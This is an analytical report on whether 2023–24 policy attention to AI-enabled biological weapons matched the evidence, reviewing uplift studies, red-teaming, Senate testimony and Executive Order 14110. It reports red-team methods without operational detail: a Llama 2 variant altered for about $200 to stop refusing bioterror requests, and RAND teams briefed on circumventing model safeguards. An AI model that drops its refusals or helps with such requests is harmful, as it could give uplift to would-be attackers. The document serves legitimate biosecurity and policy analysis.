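# Did Policy Attention to AI-Enabled Biological Weapons Track the Evidence of Risk?

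## What would it mean for policy attention to track the evidence?

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or toxin combined with a means of spreading it. The international Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975, but a few small groups have tried to make them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted anthrax attacks in 1993 and failed. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. In 2023, the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could make such attacks easier became a leading concern of AI policy. The US president's executive order on AI that October named biological threats as something to test AI models for, and the subject came up at the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, as Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. The first controlled experiments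 on whether AI helps attackers at all came out over the following months.

That order of events could suggest that policymakers acted before the evidence justified it. Policy attention tracks the evidence if it rises when results point to more danger, falls when they point to less, and focuses on the specific dangers the results support. A government can therefore fail by starting too early, reacting too late, or never reducing its attention when the evidence of danger weakens.

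### How AI could add to the danger

Two kinds of AI matter here. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. It might help a would-be attacker by explaining things they could not otherwise find or understand, helping with planning, and suggesting why an experiment failed. A biological design tool is trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that LLMs mainly increase the number of people able to do harm, while design tools increase how much harm the most skilled people can do. This distinction has since become less clear, because LLM-based agents can now operate design tools on a user's behalf.

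An attack needs much more than information. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, described it as a chain of steps: someone forms the intent, works out a method, obtains biological data such as a genome, turns the data into a living agent, tests the agent and releases it. Turning data into an agent takes materials, a laboratory and practical skill. In their mathematical model, a few actors are very capable and a great many are weak. The hardest step limits what any actor can achieve the most, and a completed attack would most probably come from one of the capable few. If some of the steps are removed, however, the many weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

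It therefore matters which step AI makes easier. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) rates almost all the obstacles to intent, planning and data as low. It rates all the obstacles to making and testing the agent (time, cost, knowledge, resources and safeguards) as high. These ratings are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are right, help with laboratory work would increase the danger far more than help with finding information.

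How much an LLM can help in the laboratory depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that written protocols leave out. Sandbrink distinguished three kinds. An LLM may be unable to teach muscle memory, such as the feel of a pipette. It may be able to supply undocumented tweaks that an expert could put into words. It may also help with knowledge scattered across several specialities, since it can draw on all of them at once.

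### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with AI than without it. An LLM that correctly answers a dangerous question shows ability, but it gives no uplift to someone who would have found the answer in a textbook anyway. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

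Organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. A claim of "significant uplift" therefore means little unless the reader knows whose performance improved, on what task, and compared with what.

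Marginal risk is the risk AI adds beyond what the internet, textbooks and other existing means already allow. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to show this risk for open models, which anyone can download. An analyst has to name the threat and the actor, describe the risk and the defences that exist without the model, give evidence of what the model adds, consider how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and state the assumptions. They checked seven published analyses of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. One of the six was the analysis of biological weapons, which had therefore not shown an added risk, although its gaps did not prove the danger unreal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model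 with existing tools.

Uplift and marginal risk can differ. In an invented example, an attack has only three steps, and an attacker with an internet connection has an 80% chance of producing a sound plan, a 5% chance of then succeeding in the laboratory, and a 25% chance of then carrying out the release. The chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the three.

| | Planning | Laboratory | Release | Whole attack |
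|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 80% | 5% | 25% | 1% |
| AI perfects the planning | 100% | 5% | 25% | 1.25% |
| AI doubles laboratory success | 80% | 10% | 25% | 2% |

An uplift of 20 percentage points in planning adds 0.25 points to the chance of a completed attack, while an uplift of only 5 points in the laboratory adds 1 point. Better planning helps this attacker little because planning was not what held them back.

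The chance of success is only part of the risk. If *n* people try, each with a chance *p* of success, and a success does harm *c*, the expected harm is *n* × *p* × *c*. Marginal risk is that product with AI minus the product without it. LLMs mostly affect *p*, though Sandbrink notes that they might also raise *n* if they make a laboratory feat look achievable and more people attempt it. Design tools could raise *c*, but *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* disputes this. It contends that ordinary laboratory methods could in principle reach any design an AI tool might produce, given enough rounds of work, and that until someone shows otherwise, the tools save time without increasing the harm.

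### What counts as evidence

Nobody can measure *n*, *p* or *c* directly, so all the evidence is partial, and some of it is much closer to real harm than the rest. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws a comparison with medicine, where researchers test a drug in increasingly realistic conditions before it goes on sale. Research on AI and biological weapons has a rough equivalent, a scale that runs from opinion to actual misuse. The scale ranks evidence only by directness, so a careful study on paper can be worth more than a careless one in a laboratory.

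Expert judgement and red-teaming are the least direct kinds of evidence. In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, value the method because one success proves that the model can give such help. But they argue that it offers no stable basis for deciding whether non-experts in general would do better with the model than without it. When expert judgement takes the form of an official warning, outsiders cannot always check the grounds for it, because security agencies restrict some of what is known about threats.

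A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models, often against human experts. Benchmarks are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, and *BioTIER* (2026), which presents one, reasonably argues that trials with human participants are too slow and expensive to replace them. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice could get at it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

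In planning studies, people write plans or protocols, with or without AI, and judges score the documents. Gupta and colleagues, in a study for Amazon, gave some participants only a search engine and others a model from the start. Another group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. This design separates how much a model helps people write a plan from how much it helps them revise one. The study also shows why the comparison group matters. Some of the instructions written with the model's help earned expert-level ratings across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons.

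A planning study cannot show that anyone could carry out the plan, and its figure for the "likelihood of success" is a specialist's estimate. Companies also run many of these studies under conditions they set themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) rates Anthropic's trials, which score written protocols, as the most relevant measure of biological risk available, but adds that outsiders cannot replicate them.

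In a wet-lab trial, people do physical laboratory work with or without AI. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, call what such a trial measures "real uplift", to distinguish it from gains in knowledge. The task has to be hard enough that few people can do it unaided, or AI has little room to help. But if almost nobody in either group finishes, the trial has too little statistical power, meaning it is unlikely to detect a real effect. For safety, the task must also be a harmless stand-in. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, split the work into separate tasks, and warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result of any such trial applies only to the models, people and tasks it used, so it becomes outdated when better models come out.

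Cases of misuse are the most direct evidence, and the scarcest. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether lack of knowledge normally stops people. A confirmed case would be a poor thing to wait for, and although it would show that somebody had used AI, investigators would still have to determine whether the AI made any difference. Because such attacks are so rare, an absence of cases is only mildly reassuring.

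Results from different kinds of study can conflict without any of them being wrong. For example, a model may outscore virologists on a written test but give a beginner little help in the lab. Chan and colleagues advise against any comparison of uplift figures across study designs.

### From speeches to binding rules

Policy attention needs its own scale, policy prominence, which measures how much a risk features in official speech, commissioned work and binding rules, both absolutely and relative to other AI risks. The relative measure matters because a hearing on biological weapons takes up time that legislators might have spent on fraud or cyberattacks.

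Speeches and hearings are the lowest grade. They take few resources, and officials can easily drop the subject later, so a plausible account of how AI might help an attacker is reason enough to raise it, provided the speaker does not present a conjecture as a finding. The middle grade covers commissioned studies and government testing, such as the work of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up. This work needs a serious possibility of harm and a question it could settle, but it does not need firm evidence beforehand, because its purpose is to collect evidence.

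Binding rules need more evidence because they burden companies and scientists who have done nothing wrong, can hold back useful research, and are harder to undo. A rule-maker should have evidence that the danger is real and that the rule would reduce it. The evidence should be stronger when the burden is heavier, so a ban needs more than a duty to report. If a measure would also stop attackers who don't use AI, evidence about the threat they pose can help justify it.

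The 2023 executive order contained provisions of both higher grades. It directed the Secretary of Defense to commission a study of how AI could increase biological risk. It also required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Not knowing how AI affected biological risk was a good reason to commission the study, but the lower threshold needed some reason to think that smaller biological models were dangerous.

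### Ran ahead, justified, vindicated

Critics argue that policymakers paid the risk more attention than the evidence justified. Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that the available science did not support the popular concern. *AI Biorisk*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that people who want to regulate AI on these grounds often fail to explain how it would suddenly enable untrained people to make a new weapon. The critics are right only if officials gave the risk more prominence than the studies available at the time could support, regardless of what was discovered later.

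Even if the critics are right about all of this, the attention could still have been justified, meaning reasonable given what was known at the time. Sandbrink took roughly this position in 2023, calling the risks "still largely speculative" but thinking it prudent to assess and mitigate them because AI might advance fast. This defence works only if the measures were in proportion to the risk and the forecasts had real grounds, such as a trend in what models could do and a believable route from that ability to harm. How far uncertainty can excuse early action is a separate argument.

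Others say that later findings showed the attention was warranted. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses how quickly the reassuring view became outdated: by April 2025, four months after the review by Peppin and colleagues, OpenAI had reversed its assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all since released models with extra biological safeguards, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. But failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one. Later findings would vindicate the attention only if they showed that AI substantially helps attackers with the steps that hold them back, and if that danger were the one the policy addressed.

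Whether policy attention was justified depends on the evidence available at the time, not on whether later events vindicated it. Suppose a government in 2023 paid for a year of laboratory testing because LLMs were improving fast and the possible harm was enormous, and neither the tests nor anything later revealed a danger. The spending was justified, even though events never vindicated it. Now suppose a legislator demanded a ban that same year because of one alarming chatbot transcript, which nobody had compared with the results of a web search, and trials years later showed novices making large gains. Events would have vindicated the demand, but the legislator had too little evidence to justify it.

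## What did governments do in 2023, and what evidence did they have?

By the time the Bletchley summit ended on 2 November 2023, US senators had heard several warnings about AI and biological weapons, seven AI companies had made safety promises to the White House, and an executive order had placed new duties on developers. In the eight months to that date, five pieces of evidence about LLMs and biology became public: a safety report OpenAI released with its model GPT-4, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a summary of a private study by the AI company Anthropic, an interim report from RAND, and a hackathon that used a model anyone could download.

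The table compares what governments did in 2023 with the evidence they had. The last column shows whether the researchers compared people using AI with people who had only other sources, such as a search engine, because a study cannot measure uplift without that comparison.

| Date in 2023 | Policy step | Public evidence | Comparison without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | RAND's president warns a Senate committee | None cited on biology | – |
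| March | | GPT-4 system card: testers probe the model for dangerous abilities | None reported |
| June | | MIT classroom exercise: three groups question chatbots for an hour | No |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments | | |
| 25 July | Senate hearing on AI rules | Anthropic's six-month study, in summary | Not disclosed |
| October | | RAND's interim report: teams play attackers with LLMs | Planned, no results yet |
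| October | | Hackathon: 17 people question two versions of one open model | No |
| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | | |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit | | |

### Warnings in the spring

The first warning in the table came from RAND's president, Jason Matheny. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) listed the design of advanced biological weapons among the security threats from AI, along with new cyberweapons and large-scale disinformation. The last of his eight recommendations was to spend more on biosecurity and biodefence, because AI might help someone design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones. He cited sources for his claims about China's AI strategy and military uses of AI, but no study for the claim about pathogens. He had already told the House intelligence committee that AI and synthetic biology were two significant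 threats, according to RAND (2023). In April he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that using large models to develop "very capable biological weapons" posed grave risks, as reported in FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

Matheny's March testimony was about pathogens worse than existing ones, which would make a successful attack more harmful. The studies that followed tested whether chatbots help untrained people obtain existing pathogens, so none of them tested his claim. Making an untested claim was acceptable in testimony because he presented it as a possibility, and spending on biodefence would also help against natural outbreaks.

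OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month, with a "system card" that described the model's risks. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) reviewed the card's evidence on biology and chemistry in *Propaganda or Science*. Testers using a version without the usual safeguards found that it readily re-engineered some biochemical compounds already described online and could identify mutations that might make a pathogen more harmful. In a separate demonstration, a tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical database and tools for planning and purchasing, and got it to order chemicals similar to a cancer drug.

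1a3orn took the result about known compounds as evidence that GPT-4 posed no threat beyond that of the open internet. That conclusion goes too far, since re-engineering a compound takes more than looking it up. But OpenAI did not report how well the testers would have done with a search engine, and anyone able to connect GPT-4 to specialist chemistry tools probably needed its help less than a beginner would.

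### An hour with chatbots

The MIT exercise addressed the worry about untrained people more directly. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a session in a course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors without graduate training in the sciences formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour and one computer with access to GPT-4 and several other chatbots, and tried to get the chatbots to guide them towards obtaining a pathogen likely to cause a pandemic. They could also use search engines on their own devices. The paper is based on the groups' reports of what they learned.

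The chatbots named four candidate viruses, outlined how scientists produce such viruses, and suggested where to buy materials or expertise. Soice and colleagues judged that the published methods the chatbots pointed to were the ones an expert would have chosen. They also found mistakes, including a missed requirement for one of the viruses, and thought a deliberate pandemic unlikely with any of the four. One would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but they judged it out of reach for non-scientists, and they doubted that the other three would spread widely. They wrote that LLMs "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They attributed this mostly to limited public knowledge of which viruses could cause pandemics, and concluded that LLMs would make such agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them.

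The exercise cannot support that conclusion because no group tried the same task with search engines alone, and nobody tested whether the participants could have done any of the laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledged some of the exercise's limits, calling it a qualitative classroom exercise and saying that they had not kept detailed records or repeated the prompts. It does show that the chatbots of early 2023 rarely refused to discuss these subjects, a finding about safeguards that does not require a comparison group.

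In the same month, Sandbrink left open whether current LLMs taught such subjects better than search engines. He suggested that they might, then or later, because an LLM can explain a subject at a beginner's level and bring up things the user did not know to ask about. Anyone in government who read both papers in June 2023 had a plausible account of how LLMs could help an attacker, but no measurement of how much they helped.

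### The July hearing

On 21 July the White House announced commitments from seven leading AI companies, including promises about safety testing. Four days later Senator Richard Blumenthal, chairing a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, welcomed them as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

The most influential evidence of the year came out at that hearing, but almost nobody could examine it. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive reported that the company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Amodei told the senators that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that current models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation"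 suggested a substantial risk that, without added safeguards, models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

Amodei explained what he was extrapolating. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply to roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or between about 30 and 8,000 times over two to three years. They were a good reason to expect much better models, but they don't show how much better a model must be to supply a particular missing step in biology. Anthropic came closest to making that link in a blog post, which 1a3orn quotes, where it reported "indications" that larger models were more capable in this area but published no scores.

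The same post contained Anthropic's only public statement about marginal risk. After experts had spent more than 150 hours probing the models, the company thought that LLMs without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some new tasks possible. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". 1a3orn pointed out that readers could not tell what "small" meant, or whether the experts had spent a comparable amount of time looking for the same information online.

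According to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), senators of both parties were alarmed. In his written testimony, Amodei had warned of a substantial risk in two to three years if nobody put safeguards in place. Blumenthal left out that condition in his opening remarks, saying that witnesses had "put the timeline at two years" for some of the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. Amodei also became less guarded as the hearing went on. When asked what Congress should do, he urged it to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

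The headline exaggerates how much of the hearing was about biology. In the transcript, senators spend long stretches on election disinformation, phone scams, Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan, the pay of contract workers in Kenya, and songwriters' income. Biological attack was the most dramatic subject and gave the hearing its urgency, but it did not displace the other risks.

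### Two studies in October

RAND published an interim report in October. It had asked teams of experts to play attackers in fictional scenarios, and found that LLMs could produce material that might help with planning. RAND called it an "open question", in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, whether this added to the threat from harmful information already online. It did not name the models. DailyAI later reported an objection from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that an LLM might save an attacker a little time over a search engine, but the attacker would still have to do the hard laboratory work. His point about attacks was fair, but RAND had not claimed in the interim report that the models added to the danger. The study also included teams with only internet access, and the final report, which RAND announced in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024),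 compared them with the teams that used LLMs.

The hackathon addressed a narrower question, how releasing a model's weights affects its safeguards. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and once a company releases them, anyone can copy the model and alter it. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to pose as bioterrorists who were open about their aims. Participants put their requests to the standard version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and to a version altered so that it would not refuse. The target was a historical virus that the researchers thought unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.

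The standard model almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. In one to three hours, no participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus by any route, though one came very close. Participants lost a lot of time to false answers. All but one found the altered model much more helpful than the standard one.

Gopal and colleagues then questioned the altered model themselves and found that it could supply every key piece of information that participants had missed, if asked the right questions. This finding is limited because the researchers had already worked out the routes from published sources and knew what to ask.

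The experiment compared a model that refuses with an altered version that complies. All participants could search the web and none worked with the web alone, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether the altered model was any better than a search engine. It does give good evidence that safeguards on an open model do not last, because the alteration cost about $200, while training the original cost several million dollars.

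### What the executive order required

President Biden signed the order on 30 October, too soon after both October studies for either to have shaped it much. It is a very long document that also covers fraud, discrimination, jobs, privacy and immigration, but biology has a special place in it. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It also defines a class of powerful models partly by whether they could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use such weapons. Its main provisions on biology were these:

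| Provision | Who had to act | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Assess how people could misuse AI to make such weapons, and recommend any rules | Department of Homeland Security | Inquiry |
| Commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies | Department of Defense | Inquiry |
| Develop tests for dangerous abilities, including biological ones | Departments of Commerce and Energy | Inquiry |
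| Consult the public on models with open weights | Department of Commerce | Inquiry |
| Report on training, security and test results for the largest models | Companies | Obligation |
| Report on much smaller models if they are trained mainly on biological data | Developers | Obligation |
| Buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that follow a screening framework | Scientists with federal life-science funding | Obligation |

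The reporting duty was limited. Until the government issued guidance on testing, a company had to report the results of any tests it had already run on whether its model made biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use. The order did not set a standard that models had to meet, or ban or delay any release.

The summit at Bletchley Park opened two days later. Governments there signed a non-binding declaration that named biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of particular concern. Britain and the United States also announced their AI safety institutes that week, which added to the capacity for testing.

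### The missing comparison

Objections to the evidence appeared in the same week. 1a3orn proposed two conditions for treating LLMs as a biological threat: evidence that an LLM provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and evidence that a lack of this information is what stops them.

1a3orn then followed every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a well-regarded policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The best evidence was Anthropic's statements, which rested on data that outsiders could not see. Most of the rest led back to the MIT exercise.

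Some writers had also overstated what the exercise showed. A paper from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, cited it for the claim that AI systems like ChatGPT could give step-by-step instructions for creating the deadliest pathogens. But Soice and colleagues had reported that the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol.

Gopal and colleagues expected the objection that their participants could have found everything online. They replied in the paper that LLMs make information quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. 1a3orn responded by rewriting their paragraph with "Google search" in place of "LLMs". The argument still read smoothly, so if ease of access is enough to justify a ban, it would also justify banning search engines, which few people would accept. Ease of access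 could still add to the risk, though, and one commenter pointed out that small inconveniences put people off more than one would expect.

The essay was less convincing about motive. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about AI risk, had paid for much of this research, including the hackathon. 1a3orn suggested that it had either overlooked the missing control groups or got the results it wanted. Commenters replied that grantees generally chose their own projects, and that Open Philanthropy had also supported the institute whose researcher 1a3orn cited for the opposite view. They also pointed to a footnote in the policy paper stating that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. These replies do not supply the missing comparison, but they make deliberate propaganda a less likely explanation than worried people not looking hard enough for evidence against their concerns.

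*Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (2023), an Effective Altruism Forum post that linked to the essay, made a milder version of the criticism. It argued that academic research did not show strong evidence of added risk from existing LLMs, and that policy papers were too confident. It called for better experiments, run by the new safety institutes among others. The criticism was correct on the public record of early November 2023, because none of the five pieces of evidence had measured marginal risk.

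### Evidence that outsiders could not see

Defenders of the research said that researchers left some gaps deliberately, because details of a successful route to a weapon could help someone follow it. Gopal and colleagues removed the steps from their diagram and withheld the chat logs, though they offered to consider requests from readers with legitimate reasons. Amodei said he would describe Anthropic's findings only "at a very coarse level of detail".

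Withholding the steps was sensible, but it does not explain why a study has no comparison group, or why its authors cannot say whether it had one. Reporting the number of participants, the time they had, the sources they could use and their scores would not help an attacker. Anthropic could have withheld the dangerous parts and still published most of these details, as Gopal and colleagues did for their own experiment.

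Officials may still have known more than the public did. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had briefed people in government and at private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting", and he offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. If those briefings contained strong evidence, it would be unfair to judge the officials who acted on them by published work alone.

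The evidence in the briefings can only have been so strong, because Anthropic described the same study in public. The company wanted to be taken seriously and had no obvious reason to play down its results, yet it reported that the help from AI models was incomplete and unreliable, and that its effect was probably small. Unless Anthropic was understating its findings, officials would have seen early signs of a danger, along with a forecast. They would naturally find that worrying, but their worry is not a measure of the risk.

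Anthropic sells access to models that it keeps on its own servers. It was therefore also awkward that its chief executive, Amodei, was asking for mandatory tests and warning about where open models were heading, based on results that the developers of open models could not check. The results could still have been correct, and Amodei told the same hearing that the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited". But this arrangement gave the government a good reason to do its own testing, as he recommended.

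### Studies about a future risk

One of the hackathon study's co-authors replied to 1a3orn in the comments and conceded that the study would have been much more rigorous with a group that had only Google. The co-author wrote that the team had discussed including such a group and decided against it. Without it, the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

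But the paper was about future models. Gopal and colleagues reasoned that the standard model's refusals could stand in for the near-perfect safeguards of a later model, and that readers could imagine the altered model's answers becoming more complete and accurate. They wrote that current models had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good, but predicted without qualification that "Future models will."

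This reply works for half of the argument. The hackathon supports the claim that people will be able to strip the safeguards from future open models, since the weakness comes from releasing the weights and depends little on the model's capability. The other half, that those models will contain enough knowledge to help an attacker, is a forecast, and the experiment provides very little evidence for it. 1a3orn reasonably asked why anyone would run an experiment on current models to support a conclusion about later ones if the result would not affect that conclusion. The co-author said that a demonstration made the point clearer to policymakers. It can, but policymakers may also mistake it for a measurement.

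The two sides disagreed about the likely effects of LLMs as well as about method. The co-author saw LLMs as cheap expert tutors, and asked whether the sceptics would bet that LLMs would have almost no effect on drug development or general biology over the next three to ten years. If not, the co-author argued, they needed to explain why weapons would be different. 1a3orn expected LLMs to speed up laboratory work for everyone, as a spreadsheet does, and thought that this might be good on balance. Nearly all the useful questions are innocent, so an attacker could ask a closed model too.

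They also disagreed about what holds attackers back. As a beginner in a laboratory, the co-author had struggled with questions such as how to check that a step had worked, which a senior student or an LLM could answer. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology thought that practical skill was the main barrier, and that anyone able to follow an LLM's complicated instructions could have found the information without the LLM. Both were arguing from experience, and in November 2023 nobody had published a trial that could settle the question.

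### Inquiry or obligation?

In 2023, governments mostly discussed or studied the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons. The hearings produced no law that year, the companies' commitments were voluntary, and most of the order's biological provisions directed government departments to gather information. The published work was weak, but it showed a serious possibility of harm, and this kind of inquiry needs little more justification than that.

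Governments also did much less than the people presenting the evidence had asked for. Amodei wanted a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who testified beside him, suggested that governments prevent further releases of large open models. Soice and colleagues wanted outside experts to evaluate every new LLM larger than GPT-3, a model from 2020, before the public could use it. Gopal and colleagues proposed making developers who release a model's weights liable for any catastrophe that follows and requiring them to insure against it. Any of these measures would have been hard to defend on the evidence available in 2023. The order sent the question of open models to a public consultation.

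The order's obligations need more evidence to justify them than its studies do. The general duty to report applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Gopal and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 2 using about 1.7 million hours of processing on A100 chips, each of which performs at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second. That gives a total of at most about 2 × 10^24 operations, some fifty times below the threshold. The duty was therefore aimed at models much larger than Llama 2, the one used in the hackathon. Reporting was an easy way to learn about these larger models early, and it served several purposes besides biology, so a reasonable forecast was enough to justify it. The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report them. RAND's Jeff Alstott had put a requirement on such clusters first among six proposed actions in his September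 testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Alstott).

DNA screening had the best support of the three obligations, and most of that support had nothing to do with AI. According to Soice and colleagues, experts had known since 2006 that every seller ought to screen its orders, yet many companies still did not. Screening also works against an attacker who learned everything from a textbook rather than from AI. The order justified screening partly by claiming that AI "could" substantially increase the risk of misuse. It offered no evidence for this claim, but screening was worth having even if the claim was false. The requirement reached private buyers only through the conditions on federal research money.

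The lower threshold for biological models had the weakest evidence behind it. Developers had to report any model trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. All five pieces of public evidence were about general-purpose LLMs, and none tested a biological design tool. The case for a special rule was an argument, made by Matheny, Sandbrink and others, that such tools might one day help skilled people make something worse than anything in nature. The drafting was also awkward, because the reporting duty covered models that were trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, which hardly describes a model trained mainly on genetic sequences. Reporting is a small burden, so a good argument might have been enough to justify the rule, but the order contains no such argument and no explanation for the 10^23 figure.

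## What did the first controlled studies find, and what could they rule out?

In the last week of January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment with the comparison that the 2023 studies had lacked. Both randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. Neither found a statistically significant difference between the groups. But both experiments were small, and within months commentators were drawing conclusions that experiments of that size cannot support.

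### RAND's fifteen teams

On 25 January, RAND announced its final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In the study, 45 researchers played attackers in teams of three. Of these, 27 came from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

Twelve of the teams made up the main experiment. RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with LLM experience. The attackers in its four scenarios were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Three teams worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, and the other two also had an LLM, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". Mouton and colleagues chose not to name the models, but Gupta and colleagues later described the study as a test of GPT-4.

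The teams had seven weeks, and no more than 80 hours per person, to write a plan of attack. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The judges first scored on their own, then met for two days to hear the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and scored again. Mouton and colleagues measured overall "viability" as the geometric mean of the biology and security scores (the square root of their product). This penalises a plan that scores poorly in one area. Scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.

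| Viability score | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The plans written with an LLM averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points lower than those written without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the LLMs made no difference, chance variation between teams would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 64% of the time. The LLM teams scored 0.75 points lower on biology and 0.31 points higher on operations, but neither difference was statistically significant.

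No plan reached 7, the lowest "satisfactory" score. Mouton and colleagues thought this might partly reflect how hard biological attacks are. They cited a database that lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years. That is about 0.02%, although they give it as 0.0001%.

Refusals probably explain part of the result. RAND had briefed the teams on how to get past a model's safeguards, but LLM A still refused many detailed questions, and its users turned to the internet instead. One team found LLM A "hard to even use as a research assistant". LLM B answered more readily, but its answers came in small pieces and contained mistakes, so its users lost time checking what it told them. The team with the lowest score in the table had been pleased with LLM B's help.

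The result from Mouton and colleagues applies to chatbots as companies offered them in the summer of 2023, because the study did not test models without safeguards. A commenter in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that the result held for open models with their safeguards removed.

RAND ran three extra teams on the third scenario, all with an LLM. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. RAND added the third team because other teams were struggling with LLM refusals. Its members were skilled at getting around safeguards, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams.

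That score is weak evidence of what an unrestricted model could do. After reading the chat logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed its success mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature. Also, only four judges scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

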